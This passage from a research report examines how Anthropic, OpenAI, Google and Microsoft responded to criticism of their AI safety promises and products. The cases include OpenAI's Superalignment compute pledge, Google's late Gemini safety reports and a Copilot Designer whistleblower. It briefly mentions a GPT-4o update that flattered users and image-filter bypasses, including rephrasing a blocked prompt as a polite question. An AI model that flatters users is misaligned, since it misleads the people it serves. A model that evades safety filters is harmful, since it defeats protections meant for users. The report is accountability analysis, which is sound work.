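| Release everyone from non-disparagement terms and stop using them | Partial remedy, mostly before the list | The OpenAI scandal and Habryka's comment |
| Give outside auditors good access before release and let them publish | At least a partial remedy by October 2026 | No link to the list shown |
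| Publish the Trust agreement | Remedy, October 2026 | Anthropic's stock-market listing |

The bug bounty came first, and Stein-Perlman marked it "Done!" on his list. The timing is equally consistent with the post having prompted Anthropic to act and with Anthropic having already been preparing the bounty. Under McCandlish's July reply, Stein-Perlman had responded "yay" to something he was told about the bounty, so there was probably encouraging news before the list went online.

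On auditors, Hatfield-Dodds replied that AI safety had no established auditors or audit standards yet. He asked how a lab should choose among dozens of would-be auditors, and whether they could keep privileged access secure. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by October 2026 Anthropic had agreed to take embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. The obstacles Hatfield-Dodds described may have shrunk in the two years between, and the access that the evaluator METR received that October has a separate history.

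He gave similar reasons on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He said the research area was less than a year old and Anthropic was hiring specialists in it. He rejected a request to publish the computing power and size of each model because he had never seen a compelling argument that this would make anyone safer. Stein-Perlman had no firm view on this request and had included it because most of his peers wanted it.

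### The Trust agreement

One of the most substantial requests on the list concerned the Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members with no financial stake in the company, who can choose and remove some of its directors, and eventually a majority. How much protection this gives depends on who can overrule or dissolve the Trust. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust agreement, clear up its ambiguities and promise to tell the public quickly about major changes. Hatfield-Dodds answered that changes to the Trust would already require an update to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. That partly met the request for disclosure of changes, but outsiders still couldn't read the agreement.

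Stein-Perlman also obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation from the State of Delaware and shared them online, where Willison (2026) found them. On 7 October 2026, the LessWrong user loops (2026) examined the latest certificate in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still not public. The user presumed but could not confirm that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust.

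Nineteen days later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement among the filing's 33 exhibits. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Investors would want to know who controls the board before buying shares, which explains the timing far better than a forum post from 2024 does.

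The filing let outsiders start to answer Stein-Perlman's question. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that, according to the filing, the Trust would elect most of the directors, while the seven cofounders would hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Stein-Perlman had been right that the details mattered, but Anthropic released them only after more than two years, for a stock-market listing.

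### Whether public criticism makes labs less open

Two and a half days after posting the list, Stein-Perlman added that he still thought it was fine but that publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention. By then the discussion had moved from his requests to how Anthropic talks to its critics.

Hatfield-Dodds said he felt free to discuss his views in public but found it exhausting. He had to protect confidential information without misleading anyone, so he routinely ran comments past several colleagues and often redrafted them. If he misremembered something, he said, people would treat him as a liar, and he probably couldn't correct the record. He blamed a loud minority for making the AI safety community the most hostile environment he spent time in, and he understood why many of his colleagues stayed away. A commenter who worked in policy agreed, and worried that critics were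 giving lab staff a reason to say even less.

Some critics thought he had misplaced the blame. Adam Scholl guessed that public discussion was stressful mainly because Anthropic's safety plan was hard to defend. Another commenter said this read more like an insult than a considered explanation, since anyone who had to be that careful about confidentiality would find public discussion stressful. Another critic blamed the company's confidentiality rules. Anthropic staff had told this critic that they wanted to explain how the Responsible Scaling Policy might improve but were not allowed to. A company can have good commercial reasons to hide how it trains its models, but those reasons don't apply as easily to its safety policy. Hatfield-Dodds defended the rules, saying facts are so entangled that keeping everything confidential by default was the only workable policy. The critic replied that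 Anthropic should then pay people to work out what it could safely publish and to answer questions about it.

Critics also said that outsiders cannot check assurances about what happens inside the company. This matters more when a company's safety policy leaves a lot to its own judgement. One critic argued that the policy said little about what Anthropic would do if a test found a dangerous ability in a model, so the public needed to hear from employees how such decisions get made. Hatfield-Dodds may well be right that hostility makes staff quieter, but politer critics could not have checked what he told them either.

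Critics can still make their complaints easier to answer. After the long critique of Anthropic in November 2025, one reader told its author that it mixed evidence with inference and mostly spread distrust. He would have preferred a few well-supported claims, each about a clear standard Anthropic had broken. The events of 2024 give this view some support. Habryka made one specific accusation, which a former employee could confirm, and Anthropic responded within days. Anthropic had also promised the bug bounty and not yet delivered it. But many of the other requests were for the company to do more of something, and Hatfield-Dodds could reply that it had already considered the trade-off.

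The same reader admitted that his standard would make criticism harder. It would be especially difficult to meet when the evidence is confidential under a contract. Habryka had no document he could show, and if he had waited until he could prove his claim in public, Nanda might still have been unable to confirm it.

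## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The main team doing this research then repeatedly asked for more computing power, and executives usually refused, according to people who knew its work. The shortage became public in May 2024, the same week OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI later restated its promise in broader terms, but nobody has shown that the publicity led it to give the research any more computing power.

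### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI named the team Superalignment and put Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge. Aligning an AI system means getting it to act as people intend. In 2023 companies did this mainly by having people compare a chatbot's answers, then training the chatbot to give more of the kind they preferred. Leike told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that this method would stop working once AI systems did things too complicated for people to judge. For example, people can't mark down a huge program for a flaw they can't find.

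In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set the team a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it at enormous scale to work out how to align stronger systems. To establish first that it could trust that system, the team intended to use AI to help people check AI's work, search inside models for signs of problems, and deliberately train some models to misbehave to see whether its tests caught them.

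Leike told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that his team's main bet was to "turn compute into alignment", so it needed a lot of compute but few people. He had about 20 and thought he would probably never have more than 100. He wanted a share of compute large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but he thought that if it were much larger, people could fairly doubt that OpenAI would still be able to train leading models.

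The announcement stated the promise twice. After introducing the team, OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the 20% was for "the next four years" and for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and that it expected many teams to contribute. The first version sounds as if the compute was for the new team alone, but the second sounds as if other teams could use it too. Leike took the second view at the time, telling Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team", since another group might take a method his team had invented and use much of the compute to run it at scale.

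"Secured to date" also had a narrower meaning than many people assumed. Leike said it covered the computing power OpenAI could already use or had ordered, but not later purchases. Some outlets, including the South China Morning Post, presented the pledge simply as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. When Filan asked whether the share would keep pace as the company grew, Leike said it depended on how things went. He didn't know how much the team would need, but he was "pretty optimistic" that it could get more if it had a good use for it.

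### The refusals

That optimism was misplaced, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune story based on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the sources said Superalignment's never came close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

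Despite the shortage of computing power, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising superintelligence. One source said the shortage delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing in the company to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The two accounts can both be partly true, since a budget can start too small and then get harder to defend. But if the trouble began in November, OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise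 until a power struggle got in the way. If it began at the start, OpenAI probably never made room for the promise in its budgets.

An April 2026 *New Yorker* profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz supports the second explanation. It drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. In passages that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

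The profile also reports that Leike complained privately to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the matter because the commitment had never been realistic. If this is accurate, OpenAI's leadership understood the concern and rejected it. Leike spoke to the magazine by name and called the promised effort "a pretty effective retention tool", but it is unclear whether he was also the source for the exchange with Murati.

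The two investigations agree well, though they may not be independent. The team had only about 25 members when it ended, so Fortune and the *New Yorker* could easily have spoken to some of the same people. Fortune's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity. The best evidence from a named source comes from Leike, who wrote on X after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". This confirms a shortage, but not its size or the individual refusals. By the grades used in this report, the shortage is attested, and the percentages and refusals are reported.

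### What a fifth could mean

One of Fortune's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. These readings imply very different amounts of compute when a company's total is growing.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chips OpenAI had secured in 2023 could do 100 units of computing work a year, and that OpenAI's yearly compute then tripled each year, from 100 units in the first year to 300, 900 and 2,700. If OpenAI reserved a fifth of the 2023 chips for safety research for all four years, the research would get 20 units every year. If it instead spread a total of 20 units evenly over the four years, the research would get 5 units a year. The percentages in the table are shares of OpenAI's total compute in each year.

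| Reading of the pledge | Units in each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Would 1–2% in year 1 breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | Yes |
| 20 units in total, split evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | Yes |
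| 20 units in total, mostly in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | No |

The first year matters most because the team lasted only about ten months. A share of 1% to 2% in that year breaks the pledge under every reading except the last, though this is less clear for the even split if OpenAI grew quickly. By the spring of 2024, its total might already have been near the 300 units of year two, and 1% to 2% of that is 3 to 6 units a year. The team would have been getting its 5 units only near the top of that range.

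The last reading is legalistic, but it has some support. Leike told Filan that he hoped to have the automated researcher mostly finished in about three years. Running it in huge numbers would come after that, so the plan called for the most compute near the end. He also said the team still had a lot of work to do to find out how to spend its share wisely. But the team did find uses for compute and couldn't get it. If executives planned to deliver most of the compute later, they had good reason to tell the people who kept asking, and apparently they never did.

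In the example, OpenAI's compute over the four years adds up to 4,000 units, so the 20 units required by the third and fourth readings are half of one percent. Giving the team 1% each year would provide 40 units, twice that requirement. With growth this fast, the team could receive a tiny share of OpenAI's compute while the company stayed on course to keep its promise as worded. Even giving the team the old chips would fit a literal reading, since the compute secured by mid-2023 would become some of OpenAI's oldest as it bought more.

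The figure of 1% to 2% therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its word. But the team had good grounds for complaint, however the pledge is read. OpenAI had announced the pledge as a sign of how seriously it took the problem and used it to recruit researchers, few of whom can have expected 1% and a series of refusals.

### What publicity changed

Leike announced his resignation on Tuesday 14 May 2024 with a post that Fortune quoted in full as "I resigned." He gave his reasons that Friday, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Kahn's story about the refused requests came out the following Tuesday.

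By then the team that was supposed to receive the compute no longer existed. OpenAI had told the remaining members it was moving them to other parts of the company. Both leaders had just resigned, which explains the dissolution better than the publicity does. OpenAI could still have given the compute to the same researchers in their new jobs, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's posts with thanks and a promise to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models then in development much more than methods for controlling future, more powerful ones. This was a move away from the work for which OpenAI had promised the compute, though it is a defensible approach to making AI safe, and many researchers think they learn most from real systems. By August, nearly half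 of the staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

The outcome is therefore "words only". Private complaints failed and public ones did little better, so this case doesn't support even the weak form of the claim. It does suggest that timing matters. Former employees could still benefit from new exit terms after leaving OpenAI, but a research team needs its compute while the team exists. If Leike or his colleagues had gone public in January, OpenAI would still have had a team to give the compute to. Doing so would also have been much riskier for them, because they still had jobs to lose.

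### The promise restated

On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman, citing Kahn's story among others. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was.

When the senators paraphrased the pledge, they left out "secured to date", which made it sound larger than it was, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which covers far more. OpenAI's reply also used the broader term. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, assured the senators that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise. In his letter, Kwon described it as at least 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, for AI safety, over "a multi-year period". He added that it had always been meant for safety efforts across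 the company, not for one team. Altman said much the same in public on 1 August. In his answer on the pledge, Kwon gave no figure for how much compute OpenAI had used so far.

Critics objected that OpenAI was rewriting a promise it had made to the Superalignment team. OpenAI's position is stronger than it first appears, because the original announcement mentioned many teams and Leike himself said within weeks that the compute was for the problem rather than specifically for the team. One critic who had accused OpenAI of gaslighting later accepted this, but still thought it had violated the spirit of the pledge by giving the team neither the compute nor a delivery date.

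The change of purpose is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. The 2024 wording, "AI safety", covers both. OpenAI could therefore count compute it would have spent anyway on stopping a chatbot from helping with crimes, and meet the pledge without adding anything to the research it had announced.

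Murati's reported remark is also hard to reconcile with Kwon's letter, because OpenAI could hardly have been upholding the commitment all along if it had never been realistic. She may have meant only that one small team could not have the whole 20%, which would be consistent with the letter. But then she could have told Leike which other teams were using the rest.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any later account of how much of the 20% it has used, or on what. A similar number appeared in August 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported on new safeguards at the company in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had introduced them after a security incident involving its models and early signs that an upcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The match with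 the 2023 figure seems to be a coincidence, since monitoring overhead is the extra compute used to watch models, while the pledge was a fixed quantity of compute for research into controlling much stronger ones. Nothing shows that OpenAI counts the monitoring towards its pledge, although the wording it gave the senators would probably allow it to.

The original four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time to meet the more lenient readings of the pledge. In the example above, it could supply all 20 units in the final year using less than 1% of that year's compute. Outsiders could not tell whether it had unless OpenAI published how it divides its compute.

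## Google's late safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

Google had also made public safety promises, including one to report what its most advanced AI models can do. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published a thin one three weeks later and fuller ones after that. In August, when 60 British parliamentarians complained, it named some of the outside groups that had tested the model. Nobody has shown that anyone raised the problem with Google privately before reporters raised it, so the case is mainly evidence of how a lab responds to public complaints, not private ones.

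### Model cards and the Seoul commitments

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe it and report its safety tests. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says such cards are meant to provide essential information, "including known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". Outsiders use them to check whether a company looked for serious dangers, such as the model helping someone make biological weapons, and what it found.

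Google had promised this sort of reporting three times. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major new models, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities where it could responsibly disclose them. It accepted a similar code from the G7 countries that October. Its critics relied most on the third promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 organisations made at a summit in Seoul. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Government, gives the summit's dates as 21 and 22 May 2024, although some press accounts put it in February.

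The commitments are voluntary. Four parts of the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, matter here:

- Companies will publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
- They will assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" (paragraph I).
- They will be open about how they do this, unless openness would increase risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information (paragraph VII).
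- They will explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII).

The text has no deadline for any of this reporting, and no definition of deployment.

### From release to test results

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model for developers and paying subscribers. Four days later it opened the model to all Gemini app users, still without having published a model card. It said in a post reproduced by Android Authority (2025) that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

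Reporters were already asking about the missing model card. On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had run internal tests before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, by which time anyone could use the model for free, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental. She said Google would publish one when it launched the model for production.

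Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that Google had not yet published safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had also asked Google whether it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart, the government bodies that test advanced models. Google did not answer that question, though it had given the UK institute earlier versions of Gemini.

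The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and consisted largely of benchmark scores, with a brief section on safety. Google gave the results of its automated safety tests only as changes from an older model, such as a 3.6% fall in text answers that broke its rules, so readers couldn't tell how often the new model broke them. The card listed the main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and sounding "preachy". It mentioned no outside testers and gave no results on dangerous abilities, though Google promised a report on those soon. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

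On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that did contain these results. They came from tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that defines levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold below each level as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of these levels, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. Google thought a version released in the next few months might reach the level itself, and said it was speeding up its safeguards and would test more often.

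Google published this finding, the most important one about the model's safety, 34 days after the release. Readers could not have inferred it from the first model card.

### When Google ran the tests

Bankston had suggested that the first card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety testing, or because it had decided to withhold the results until it fully released the model.

Google's documents are consistent with both possibilities. In the first card, Google listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among its evaluations and wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release". By the 9 May update, it had removed those three words and explained that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the dangerous levels.

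That reasoning follows from the framework, in which Google sets alert thresholds well below the dangerous levels. If one model stays under a threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the dangerous level. Google may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its predecessor's results and tested the new model for dangerous abilities later. The change of wording is weak evidence for this, because the updated card also covered a second version of the model, released in May, and someone may have edited the sentence only for style. But if Google did run these tests after the release, it had no results to publish on 25 March, and its critics had more reason to complain about the testing than about the documentation.

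### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a moratorium on the most advanced AI development, took up the case. It protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June with three demands, listed in PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). On 29 August its British branch repeated them in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Press reports counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from Westminster and the devolved legislatures. They asked Google to:

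- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models
- say, for each release, which government agencies and independent groups tested the model, and exactly when

The letter was unfair in one respect. It complained that Google had published only a "minimal" card with no substantive detail about outside evaluations, but it did not mention the technical report Google had published in June, *Gemini 2.5*, which has about three pages on outside testing. Google had paid several independent groups to test the model for some weeks using their own methods. In one group, specialists played attackers planning a chemical or biological attack and found the model's instructions too broad to enable one. However, Google did not name any of the groups, and it gave them a preview version from May, which was neither the model it released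 in March nor the final one.

Google disclosed more after the letter. It told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, though it did so only after the release on 25 March.

When testers get access matters because government testing has sometimes led labs to fix faults, and testers who get a model late can't find those faults before the public has it. Google was probably not the only lab to give access late. Four major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to allow testing of their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

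### Whether Google broke its word

Google has denied any breach. In April it called the suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In August a spokesperson said that it was fulfilling them, and that its models underwent rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". This was accurate, but the spokesperson did not say when the institute had done its checks.

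Zach Stein-Perlman, who had sent Anthropic the list of requests a year earlier, also disliked the letter. He pointed out that Google had promised to report its models' capabilities publicly but had not promised to do so by the day of release. He thought release was a poor moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from a company's internal use of a model, which can start well before the public gets it. He also thought other companies were much worse, and ranked Google third or better at publishing its test results.

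The comparison with other companies is fair. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and also took 22 days to publish a safety report. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was not a frontier model. When the parliamentarians wrote their letter, xAI had still not published a report on Grok 4, which it had released in July. PauseAI UK's director said his group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is based in London.

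The argument about deadlines is less convincing. People who disagreed with Stein-Perlman said that a promise to inform the public naturally means doing so in time to be useful, and that Google could have stated a delay of a month or two if it wanted one. A fixed deadline could still do harm. One participant in the discussion preferred to allow a month after release, because a same-day rule might make safety staff rush their tests.

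Google's record is hardest to defend on Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments. Google had promised to explain how governments take part in assessing its models, but when reporters asked, it did not answer for almost five months. The June report partly explained the role of other outsiders but did not name them. Stein-Perlman later accepted that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, though he didn't much care about these particular ones.

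### No private complaint on record

Fortune made the earliest known approach to Google about the missing model card, sending questions that the company first answered on 2 April. Neither the press coverage nor *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a chronology by the campaign group PauseAI, mentions anyone raising the issue privately before then. Fortune's questions were private only in a narrow sense, because a company that receives a reporter's email expects a story to follow.

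Google's safety staff may have argued internally for an earlier model card, and the UK institute may have asked for earlier access. Nobody has produced evidence of either, so this report grades the private concerns "not shown". The evidence shows only that Google was late to answer a public complaint, which can't support even the weak form of the claim.

### What publicity changed

The public half is still useful, because Google had said in advance that it would do some of what it later did.

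| What Google did | What it had said beforehand | Probable effect of publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Published a short card, 16 April | A report was "forthcoming" (2 April); a card would come with the production launch (3 April) | May have brought the card forward |
| Added results on dangerous abilities, 28 April | A report on these was "coming soon" (16 April) | May have affected the timing and the amount of detail |
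| Published the technical report, June | It would publish one per model family, after full release | Probably little |
| Named three testers and disclosed when the UK institute got the model, August | Nothing known | Very probably the cause |

The press may have hurried the first card, since Google published it while the model was still a preview, about two months before the full release and earlier than Doshi's explanation implied. But Google may have counted the preview as the launch, and a week before Fortune ran its first story, Google had told the magazine that a report was coming. Bankston's criticism can't have prompted Google's promise of further results, because the card he criticised already contained it.

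The August disclosures are different because Google made them when TIME asked about a letter from parliamentarians, and nothing suggests that it had planned to. It had left out its testers' names in April, May and June, and had not answered questions about governments. The remedy was partial, since Google documented Gemini 2.5 Pro and told TIME who had tested it, but does not appear to have adopted the letter's definition of deployment or published a timeline for future reports.

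### Documentation for later models

Google published safety documentation much faster for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, which it launched on 18 November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) was online that day, and The Stack's launch story already linked to a separate report on dangerous abilities. Google wrote that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones.

Google's old policy may explain the timing of Gemini 3's model card just as well as the letter does. Doshi had said that cards come with a production launch, and The Stack described Gemini 3 as generally available from the first day, so Google could have published on the same schedule even if it had learned nothing from the criticism. Google seems to have gone backwards on identifying outside testers, since Mowshowitz complained that it had again not named them.

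The timing is harder to establish for Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google dated the model card only by month, February 2026. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page listed a full report on dangerous abilities only for Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the company's plan to publish its fullest account once per model family.

Gemini 4 Argon again raised the question of what counts as deployment. Google gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). On 13 October, it published an account of its safety work, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the model's card as last updated that same day, so an earlier version may have existed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also published that month, has separate sections on independent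 outside testing.

This was not a delay by the letter's definition, because the public could not use the model on 30 September. Access for a few selected partners is also much narrower than the free access Google gave everyone in March 2025. California's SB 53 was in force by then, so Google's documentation no longer depended only on voluntary promises.

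## Two product faults corrected soon after public complaint: Copilot Designer and GPT-4o

In March 2024 Microsoft blocked several prompts in its image generator, Copilot Designer, two days after the press reported an engineer's complaints about it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of users complaining that it flattered them. At both companies, unlike at Google, there is good evidence that staff had objected privately first. Both companies also acted so soon after the publicity that few other explanations fit the timing.

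### What Shane Jones reported

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft. He did not work on Copilot Designer but tested it in his spare time. The tool made pictures from written prompts using DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model. His letters, collected in Jones's *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), and his statements to the technology news site GeekWire give this sequence:

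- **1 December 2023:** Jones told his managers he had found a way around some of the guardrails that stop DALL-E 3 from making harmful images. They had him file a report in Microsoft's security system. The reply came the same day: the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, he should try OpenAI's website, and the case was closed.
- **9 December:** He reported the flaw through OpenAI's website and heard nothing.
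- **14 December:** He posted a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and told his managers. His own manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted it. He says the reasons never came, though he kept asking.
- **30 January 2024:** He wrote to two US senators, a member of Congress and Washington State's attorney general.
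- **14 February:** He proposed in an internal forum for senior leaders that Microsoft temporarily withdraw Copilot Designer. By his count the post got more than 70,000 views.

Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated the flaw Jones originally reported and that his techniques did not get past the safety filters in any of its image products. OpenAI said much the same. Microsoft added that a senior product leader had passed the report to OpenAI, which looked into it right away. If so, the December report got more attention than Jones knew, and the companies' main failure was not telling him. His letters don't describe the technique, so readers can't judge who was right about whether it worked.

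The denials don't address Jones's later complaint that Copilot Designer produced harmful images from innocent prompts. When he typed "car accident", the results included a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. Microsoft had reason to expect this, because OpenAI had warned in its DALL-E 3 system card in October 2023 that harmless prompts could occasionally produce suggestive pictures, especially of women. Jones also said that ChatGPT, which used the same image model, already had safeguards against many of these faults (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Microsoft could therefore probably have fixed some of them earlier.

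Part of the trouble was that some of Jones's reports got lost in Microsoft's reporting system. Jones found that emails to the Office of Responsible AI reached five employees, and he received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that complaints sent there were not forwarded to the product's own team. But Jones had also raised his main concern with senior managers responsible for the product. They turned down his request to withdraw it, and he then suggested that they at least add warnings and raise the age rating of the Android app. As far as he could see, they left the product on sale unchanged.

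### Two days in March

On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. The broadcaster CNBC reported on the letters that day and published its own tests of the tool. By 8 March, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), Copilot was refusing the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), and would not draw children playing assassins with assault rifles. It also warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Stuff (2024) tried the three short prompts and confirmed that they were blocked.

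These fixes were narrow. CNBC could still get images of car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces, and the prompt "automobile accident" still produced women in lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that the tool refused that prompt but produced pictures when it was rephrased as a polite question, although none showed women in lacy clothing. Blocking words is also crude, because it prevents people from getting an ordinary picture of a pro-choice campaigner and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

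Most of what Jones had asked for did not happen, or at least not publicly.

| Request | Made to | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw Copilot Designer until it is safer | Microsoft managers | Refused; Microsoft never withdrew it |
| Add warnings about known risks to the product | Microsoft managers | Not done by 6 March; no later change known |
| Change the Android rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+" | Microsoft managers | Not done by 6 March; no later change known |
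| Investigate the demand that he delete his LinkedIn letter | Microsoft's board | No public result |
| Investigate the decision to keep marketing the tool without disclosing its risks | Microsoft's board | No public result |
| Review how Microsoft handles reports of AI problems | Microsoft's board | No public result |
| Help educate parents and teachers about the risks | FTC | The FTC confirmed receipt and declined to comment |

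The whistleblower support group AIWI reached a similar conclusion in its case study *Shane Jones*. The outcome is a small, partial remedy.

Publicity very probably caused the change. Microsoft told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring and adjusting its filters, so some change might have come anyway. But Jones had described the "pro choice" pictures and the children with rifles to senior leaders three weeks earlier, and those prompts still worked when CNBC published. The term "four twenty" does not appear in the text of his letters, which suggests that Microsoft was working from the press coverage, or perhaps from the archive of more than 200 images that he sent to the board. Jones sent his letters to the board and the FTC on the day the story ran, so they may have added to the pressure.

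Microsoft had responded to press coverage in much the same way in January. Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that the company strengthened protections after the site traced the images to groups using Microsoft's image tool. An artist, Josh McDuffie, also said he had spent weeks reporting ways around the tool's safety measures without an answer.

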